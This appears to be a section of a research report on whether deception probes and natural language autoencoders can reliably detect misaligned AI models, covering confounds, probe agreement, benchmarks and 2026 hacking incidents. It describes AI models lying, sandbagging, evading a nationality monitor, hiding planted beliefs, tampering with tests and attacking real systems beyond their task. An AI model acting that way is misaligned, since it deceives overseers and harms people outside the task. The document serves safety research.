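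A control task also can't detect a confound. If every deceptive example in the training set came with an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested for this directly by inserting responses that stated no value, so none of them could be more of a lie than another. The probes still separated the contexts by which instruction the model had received. In the overnight case from the start of the report, a probe with this fault might have responded to something in the agent's instructions and nothing in its summary.

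Catching such faults requires testing probes on honest material that shares surface features with deception. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, collects such material: sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, characters with limited knowledge such as a medieval peasant, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. Existing deception probes often had high false positive rates on these examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which covers eight earlier probes and characters who state falsehoods, identifies the training data as the main thing to compare, because some mixtures of examples make it easier for a probe to separate lying from what usually accompanies it.

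The easiest lookalike test is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. One test set pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so the alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests. On this set, the probes beat the word-based classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, which suggests that they detect something beyond vocabulary. On a second set, the margin was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly measure the appearance of harm.

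Even a harmless change to a model's input can make a probe unreliable. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), researchers fitted probes to a model's activations under one prompt, where they scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. After the researchers adapted the prompt by training, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered scores similarly, so the drop needn't mean that the model had begun to work differently. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, so a developer that validated its probe on short exchanges has little reason to trust the probe's scores late in a long transcript.

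### When two probes agree

Reproducibility between probes is easy to overstate. Suppose two teams independently build deception probes and run them on the same 1,000 transcripts. Each probe flags 20, and both flag 10 of the same transcripts. The probes agree on 98% of all transcripts, but each flags only half of the transcripts that the other flags.

| | Probe B flags | Probe B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
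| Probe A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Probe A silent | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probes agree on 980 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 98%. Almost all of this comes from the 970 transcripts that neither flagged, and any two probes that rarely flag transcripts would agree on most of those. If each probe had flagged 20 transcripts at random, the probability that both flagged a given transcript would be 0.02 × 0.02 and the probability that neither did would be 0.98 × 0.98, for an expected agreement of 0.9608.

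Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, removes this element of chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so these probes are about halfway between. When one probe flags a transcript, the other has an even chance of flagging it too. If they had shared no flagged transcripts, raw agreement would still have been 96%, with a kappa slightly below zero. A developer that reports only raw agreement therefore gives almost no information about whether its probes flag the same transcripts.

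Kappa can't show which probe is right, and two probes with the same confound can agree perfectly. Low agreement is also ambiguous. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of probes built from different kinds of deception prompt on Gemma-2-9B-IT. They treat near-zero correlation between two probes as a sign of independent types of deception, and negative correlation as a sign of opposing patterns. On that reading, two probes may disagree because each accurately measures something different, even though both are called "deception probes".

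### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder has no labels to be confounded by, but its output is prose, which is harder to check than a score. Training has two stages, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor, as plain copies of the original model, can't do their jobs at first. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore begin with a warm start:

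1. They cut passages of text off at random points and record the activation at the last token, usually from a middle or late layer.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would need to keep track of at that point to predict the next words.
3. They train the verbaliser to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

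The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use Claude's descriptions. At each step, the verbaliser describes a batch of new activations. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbaliser more when that error is smaller. It also penalises the verbaliser for straying too far from ordinary language.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

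FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can do well on this score without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions separately. They built five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and checked whether someone could recover it from the description. Scores on these tasks rose during training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were modest, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. To look for hidden codes, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated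 them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The most relevant test for an alarm was whether the method could detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Because no one can observe that suspicion directly, the researchers changed the circumstances and checked whether the readings changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned a test more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote a prompt to be more realistic. Steering the model's activations towards or away from the suspicion changed the readings in the same direction. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

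However, the method missed a known positive. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion left it out. They treat the readings as relative, for comparing conditions, and don't claim that a reading of 20% means a 20% probability. A trigger with a fixed threshold would need that kind of calibration.

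### Catching invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the original text and found that general themes were right more often than names, and names more often than details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later set of experiments, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

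Two checks help a reader spot false claims in the descriptions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the researchers found this too noisy to settle individual cases. Both results concern claims about the input, which a reader can check against the text. The claims that would matter for a commitment are about what the model intends, and they can't be checked this way.

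Later work found the reconstruction score (FVE) to be even weaker evidence than this suggests. *How robust* warm-started an autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions were far more truthful, and its FVE was slightly lower, at 0.61. The small model may therefore exaggerate the problem, but a high FVE clearly doesn't rule out false descriptions.

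In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In a publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the method also missed much information that was known to be present. Still, the score appeared to depend mainly on the general subject of the text, and many of the specifics seemed to be absent from the activation.

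On artificial data whose true content was known, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement reliably stood for something the reconstructor could use. The earlier translation test doesn't exclude such codes, because a paraphrase keeps the false content and the code could survive it. Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. It could still use the true claims, but the coded ones lost most of their effect. This is close to sending a sample to a second laboratory, and a developer could do the same with its own system, though it would need to train another reconstructor.

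### Changing the feature to see what happens

A causal check changes the feature and tests whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's name predicts, whereas the checks so far have concerned only what a reading correlates with. The Anthropic researchers who steered with the desperation features give a simpler example, in which two features both responded strongly to the word "green" and looked alike by the usual descriptions. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. The other concerned colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer only when the researchers asked for the code for green.

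They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each containing one that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given the passages that most activated each feature. It scored 0.355 when also told which later features each one feeds into and which words it promotes. Using the passages alone, the usual way to name features, was therefore only slightly better than guessing at identifying the feature that affected the answer, at least among candidates chosen to look alike.

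Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran causal checks by editing descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than it did after a random change to its activations. That setup was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

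Negative results from such checks need careful interpretation, because a model may hold the same information along several directions, so that removing one changes little. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* states that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. *Position* also notes earlier work in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best direction for producing it. A probe that fails a causal check may still give reasonably good warnings, much as a genetic marker can predict a disease without causing it. But the developer then has less reason to expect the correlation to hold when the model or its inputs change.

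### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, not just explore them, if its claims met three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it specifies in advance how the model will behave under untried conditions. The team scored four families of methods.

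| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models learn to predict through concepts that experts have labelled, and attention methods show which parts of the input a model gives weight to. No family of methods meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues didn't score natural language autoencoders.

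They criticise steering with sparse features because a feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, and competes with other features that would explain the same behaviour equally well. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The features found can therefore depend on the training sample as well as the seed.

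The "yes" for the reproducibility of probes looks generous. Fitting the same probe to the same data gives much the same result, but Lee and colleagues also require an interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments with padding and lookalikes show how often probes fall short of that. Lee and colleagues explain why with an example in which every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" can't be told apart from one that responds to "male" until someone adds a female doctor. Likewise, if all the lies in a deception probe's training data follow an instruction to lie, those data can't show whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

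### After an update

A probe's weights refer to directions inside one version of a model, and further training can move those directions. A genetic test doesn't face this problem, because a patient's DNA isn't rewritten every few weeks. When Dingeto continued to train a model, probes fitted to the earlier version fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, since a simple linear adjustment, fitted on paired activations from the two versions without any labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Dingeto concludes that anyone who monitors a model during training needs an explicit recalibration procedure.

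Tsatsos found much less damage. He took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from them. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the first test set and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the second. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

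The two results needn't conflict. Dingeto's models were small and still in training, while Tsatsos started from finished ones. The choice of feature may also matter, since harmfulness is a property of the request, and a model presumably needs to recognise it both before and after safety training. Tsatsos cites evidence that some kinds of later training create a different mechanism for refusing requests, and takes this to mean that fine-tuning can alter the parts that safety training targets. A developer trying to make its model more honest would be targeting the same representation that its deception probe depends on.

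Using the probe as a training signal is even riskier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes how a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. The paper compares frozen probes with probes updated as the model changes and probes refitted from scratch each time.

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable error rates at a fixed threshold either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but more innocent transcripts would cross the old threshold. If scores fell, the probe would miss cases it used to catch. Dingeto's label-free adjustment might repair the directions, but resetting the threshold properly requires fresh examples from the new version, including lookalikes, with trusted labels.

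So a pass on this tier applies to one version of a model, and the developer has to pass again after each update. This takes little work for a linear probe, which needs a few hundred examples, but much more for a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning stage on an open model with 27 billion parameters. They report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, but say they didn't study this carefully.

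## Does the feature track actual misalignment?

A probe could pass all these laboratory checks and still be useless for finding misaligned models. Showing that its alarms correlate with misalignment requires a reference standard, and there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is misaligned, or even whether a single answer is deceptive.

Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC all depend on the reference standard, because each compares a detector's output with labels that people assigned. Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 answers as honest or lying and gets 10% of the labels wrong. A perfect detector would agree with 900 labels and look 90% accurate. A detector that had learned whatever cue misled the evaluator could agree with all 1,000 and look more accurate than the perfect one.

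Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field's main bottleneck is a lack of examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence. Whether an answer is strategically deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals, but researchers can see only its words and actions.

### Reflexes, performances and changed beliefs

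Smith and colleagues want detectors that catch deception like that of a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. They draw on Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 work on animal deception, which covers a range of cases that includes stick insects, which fool birds without intending anything. The poker player's kind of deception is hard to tell apart from a trained habit. For example, a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog needn't have any idea what the owner thinks. One test is to watch the dog when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it whines just the same, it is probably acting from habit.

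Behaviour that looks deceptive may be only a habit. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

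If a test set mixes reflexes with strategic deception, a detector that catches all the strategic deception might score badly because it doesn't flag the reflexes, while one that catches only reflexes might score well.

Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. MASK is a benchmark that measures how readily models lie under pressure. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and has the President ask whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that every document was secure. MASK would label this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the reply reads like a scene from a thriller, in which the agent snaps to attention and keeps a calm face. This suggests the model was playing a character rather than trying to deceive the user.

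To see whether models took such scenes seriously, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts (the instructions that set up a conversation) from six parts of MASK. They asked each model whether it would be likely to meet such a prompt in real use, and had it explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. Prompts written by real software developers served as a control. Every model except Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts, and the larger and newer models were generally more sceptical.

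A yes-or-no question about whether a prompt is realistic may itself lead a model to suspect that the prompt is fake. The researchers therefore also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a more neutral question about the most probable job of the person who would write each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. Even so, a model that calls a scenario implausible when asked may not have thought so while responding to it. The experiment gives reason to doubt MASK's labels, but it doesn't show that every lie in MASK was role-play.

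A model that appears to lie is sometimes only following instructions. In an early version of another test set, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose. A model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to add that explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have been trying to deceive him and done it badly.

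Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini. Gemini was also less stubborn when told to "pretend" to be Qwen or when assigned a far-fetched character, so obedience to the prompt is a poor explanation. If Gemini really had come to believe it was Qwen, its answer was mistaken but honest, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it. The prompt may therefore not be a good test of lying, even though the lie is simple and nothing else in the conversation gives it away.

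People usually work out what an animal believes from what it does and what it presumably wants, such as food or safety. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and in ordinary chat it only makes statements, so there is no other behavior to judge its beliefs from.

### Substitutes for a reference standard

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these difficulties and found all of them useful but insufficient.

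Researchers could drop intent and label only whether a model says something it believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to produce than schemes, and the label would still cover a model that schemes by lying. But the label depends on what the model believes, which raises the same problems as intent. A model trained to answer wrongly after a certain phrase may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. The label also misses any model that misleads by leaving things out.

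Written reasoning offers firmer labels, since few people would dispute that a model is being deceptive if it writes that it intends to mislead the user. However, this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, and that is the kind for which a developer most needs an internal signal. Every positive example would also contain words about deceiving, so a detector could learn to recognise the words instead of the deception, and the test would not reveal this. Smith and colleagues noted in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception documented so far still relied on written reasoning. They expected this reliance to weaken as models did more thinking between one word and the next, and by December 2026 Lindsey was reporting this change in the newest Claude models.

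With model organisms, researchers know what they planted, but it is usually a behaviour rather than a belief. Smith and colleagues think that models trained to underperform unless given a password are probably acting on reflex. A more ambitious method tries to plant a belief by training the model on invented documents from a world in which a false claim is true. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked in some cases but not in others, and that implausible beliefs were harder to plant. So researchers still have to infer from behaviour whether the model holds the belief, as they would for any other model. Training the organism to hide its belief makes this harder, because the better it hides the belief, the less evidence there is that it holds it.

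Real cases, such as a coding agent that tampers with its own tests, involve actions, and an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence than two contradictory statements. But real cases also have more rival explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 didn't deceive strategically in natural settings. They suggest the more practical approach of specifying the observable behavior a detector should catch and testing for that.

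Finally, Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector built on simple lies works on sophisticated ones. It might, and they don't claim otherwise, but they say developers need evidence that it does before its reading can justify a costly step such as pausing deployment.

Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee a working detector, because a probe also needs deceptive cases to share something inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often wins by discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal representation of them, since each one may just result from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like this, but the example shows that a regular pattern in a model's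 behavior doesn't prove there is a shared feature for a probe to find.

### Asking the model twice

Several research groups have nevertheless built test sets, most of which rely on asking a model the same question more than once. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models across seven datasets. To find out what a model believes, researchers question it several times with no pressure to lie. If it answers consistently, that answer is the reference standard, and a later answer that contradicts it counts as a lie.

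Existing detectors consistently failed on some types of lie, especially where the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. To find out what would help, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the data to train small neural networks to spot lies. They varied how much of the model each network could read, starting with the reply alone, then adding the probabilities of its words, then more and more hidden layers. They also varied the number of training examples from 100 to 3,000 per model. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial, while more examples and larger detectors helped modestly. Reading more layers wasn't always better on types of lie that were missing from the training data. Full access to a model may therefore not be enough for an auditor who lacks examples of the relevant types of lie.

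One suspected cause of such failures was that researchers had often trained detectors on text that the model under study hadn't written, or on models they had deliberately trained to deceive. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) instead used lies that ordinary open models told under pressure, without having been trained to tell them. The group designed 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

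Some settings put two of a model's drives in conflict. In one, researchers told a model it would be deleted unless it kept its chess rating low, then gave it a position with an obvious winning move. In another, a user stated a wrong opinion, and the researchers checked whether the model abandoned its own. In a third, the model learned from examples that a star marked the correct option. It then picked a wrong option with a star beside it and justified the choice without mentioning the star.

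To label the data, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. A stronger model, GPT-5, then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers. This review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in the setting that tested whether models judge a message more kindly when it appears to be their own. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

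In one experiment, Gemma models were fine-tuned to answer the question "did you lie?" about their own transcripts, using half the types of lie for training. Because these detectors answered in words, the experiment tests labels and transfer and provides less evidence about probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Detectors transferred to lies that resembled their training examples on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters also worked on the chess games, where models again claimed to be less able than they were. One trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

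The star setting suggests why. If the star determined the model's choice and a separate process wrote the explanation, the model may have had no access to the real reason and invented a justification without concealing anything, as people sometimes do. Hopkins and colleagues also think some of their flattery cases were reflexes, and that role-playing models may have held different beliefs while in character. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations. Under each explanation, the label "lie" is applied to something other than a lie, and a detector trained on it would learn the peculiarities of its setting.

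### Hidden beliefs that researchers have verified

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set out to correct the labels first. It examined seven existing families of model organism and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Their makers had checked only for the behaviour. Some of the underlying models were also too weak to report on themselves. Without special training, Llama 3.3 70B falsely reported having hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

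The AISI team therefore trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that reason in writing before answering. Some knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics or concealed behaviours similar to those in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted quirks. Each organism discussed its secret in its written reasoning but denied it in its answer.

The written reasoning alone wouldn't have been enough evidence, because training could have taught the models to recite a secret in their reasoning by reflex. The team also gave the organisms new tasks in which the belief would show without anyone asking about it. The organisms that knew the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of these prompts. The team didn't expect 100%, because the tasks encouraged the behaviour but didn't require it. The organism that underperformed at mathematics reasoned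 about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

For comparison, the team built a second test set in which the prompt gave the model a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct order. It used only general-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. On these prompted lies, across 31 open models of very different sizes, all four detectors they tried did better on more capable models. The table shows how the detectors did on the 13 organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

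| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after the question "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions | 0.50 |

On prompted lies from the same underlying models, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. A developer that validated its probe only on prompted lies would have expected it to be useful, but it would have performed close to chance.

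The team then used prompts to make ordinary models behave like the organisms that hid the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed here too, so they apparently can't detect this kind of secret at all. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well on the prompted models and failed only on the trained ones, so the training itself seems to have caused its failure. That is a problem for detecting misalignment that arises in training.

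The judge's good score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had accepted organisms only if their reasoning revealed the secret. A detector that reads the reasoning was almost certain to do well. Cooney and colleagues see a general circularity here. To prove that an organism is lying, its maker has to show what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only organisms whose lies somebody can detect, and the results provide little evidence about a model whose belief no known method can reveal. The team concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful as one tool among several.

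### Flagrant lies and subtle ones

Easy lies in a test set can hide how badly a detector does on hard ones. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest to detect lies told by three families of open models and by versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. EleutherAI, a research group whose team led for most of the month, has described the contest in detail. One track let detectors use only the conversation, further questions to the suspect model and a smaller trusted model as judge. The other also let them use the suspect model's activations. The contest had two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

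The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three families. The baselines are detectors that the organisers supplied.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, without internals | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI's method, without internals | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's method, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The baseline judge was already nearly perfect on Iris before anyone entered, but it did little better than chance on Notus. If Iris had been the only test set, the judge's makers could have reported an excellent lie detector.

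Doctors call this spectrum bias. Researchers often try a new test on patients with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers. These groups are easy to tell apart, so the test looks accurate. It then does worse in a clinic, where many patients have early-stage disease and many of the others have a similar condition. Teutsch and colleagues warn about this problem in early studies of genetic tests.

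In an invented example, a probe catches 95% of flagrant lies and 40% of subtle ones. Its developer validates it on 100 lies, 90 of them flagrant, and it catches about 86 of the flagrant lies and 4 of the subtle ones, a sensitivity of about 90%. In use, only 10 of every 100 lies are flagrant, and the probe catches about 46 of the 100. Its sensitivity has roughly halved because the mix of lies changed, although the probe and the frequency of lying did not. Specificity can fall in the same way if the honest examples are plain facts in validation and sarcasm or fiction in use.

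The bias is worse for internal signals than for most medical tests. People reading a model's output will usually notice flagrant lies, such as when one of the contest's fine-tuned models told users that Somalia was a delicious pasta. The cases left for a probe are the ones that behavioural monitoring has missed, which are subtle almost by definition.

EleutherAI also reported that the best baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on Iris for the Qwen family but 0.475 for Nemotron. All five linear probes the team examined inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset, giving honest answers higher scores than lies. An inverted probe is worse than a useless one because it would reassure the developer about the wrong models. The team used a probe only when a transcript involved tools and contained no factual claim for the judge to check.

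Its method scored 0.926 overall without using internals. The trusted judge answered the question itself before seeing the suspect's answer, listed the factual claims in the reply, and then assessed whether any were false or misleading. Adding internal readings and the suspect's assessment of its own transcript raised the score to 0.945. Both figures are probably too high, because the teams had tuned their methods against the validation scores for weeks. The organisers had yet to announce results on a hidden test set.

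The method succeeded because most of the lies were statements that a judge could check against its own knowledge. EleutherAI warns that as models improve, a judge weaker than the model it is checking will be less able to do this. An agent can also mislead readers of its report without stating anything false, by omitting or slanting evidence. In the hypothetical overnight case, the engineer could verify that the tests passed, but a summary that left out an inconvenient result would be harder to judge. Current benchmarks contain hardly any lies of that kind.

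### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several models acted against real people and organisations outside the exercises that were measuring their hacking ability. No one had trained or prompted them to do this to create a test set. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. That model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four further incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs, in tests built by one of its partners. These models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

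These are confirmed cases of misalignment if the word covers using methods that developers would reject. Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned and names two faults, recklessness (a readiness to cause harm to finish the task) and biased reasoning (a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue). It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

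It is much harder to say whether any of them was also strategically deceptive, because the same problems with role-play and belief arise here. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. If it believed this, it was like the actor on the stage. In July, Anthropic accepted the model's word and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that view in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

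Mythos 5's assessment changed mostly because of its behaviour. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the text explicitly stated that the system was live and on the public internet.

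Anthropic then examined the model's activations. Natural language autoencoders described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 steps (19%) where Mythos 5 had called it simulated in its written reasoning. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Where Mythos 5 was calling its surroundings simulated, the lens detected traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Both results suggest unspoken doubt. But the gap on the template lens is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoders describe a true simulation as real. They invent details often enough for that error rate to matter.

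Anthropic also searched for signs that the models were making excuses. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by saying that its actions were harmless, 4% of the descriptions (103 of 2,430) consistently mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic notes that these descriptions may simply reflect the fact that the model was writing an argument for continuing. A better comparison came from an unreleased research model, which was asked whether it would proceed if the target were certainly real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on regardless in 210 of those. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model did stop. If those were only the remaining 15 answers, this means little, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signal in 15 answers about half the time.

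Anthropic considers the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, but thinks it weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It says it puts more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The internal readings were therefore not the basis for classifying these cases as misalignment, and Anthropic might well have reached the same verdict without them.

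Axios reported in August that AISI's investigators weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October, the investigators had recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed a similar but weaker pattern. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

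This amounts to a reference standard based on conduct, close to the practical target that Smith and colleagues suggested. It also avoids mislabelling runs because of the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat them as having no real stakes. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A researcher who labelled the run by its reasoning might have called it benign.

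However, the incidents are a small validation set for probes. AISI's and Anthropic's cases total 17 runs, and these aren't independent, since nine came from one model in AISI's tests and four were repeats of a single exercise. Even if they were independent, a probe that flagged every one could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 80%, on a 95% confidence interval.

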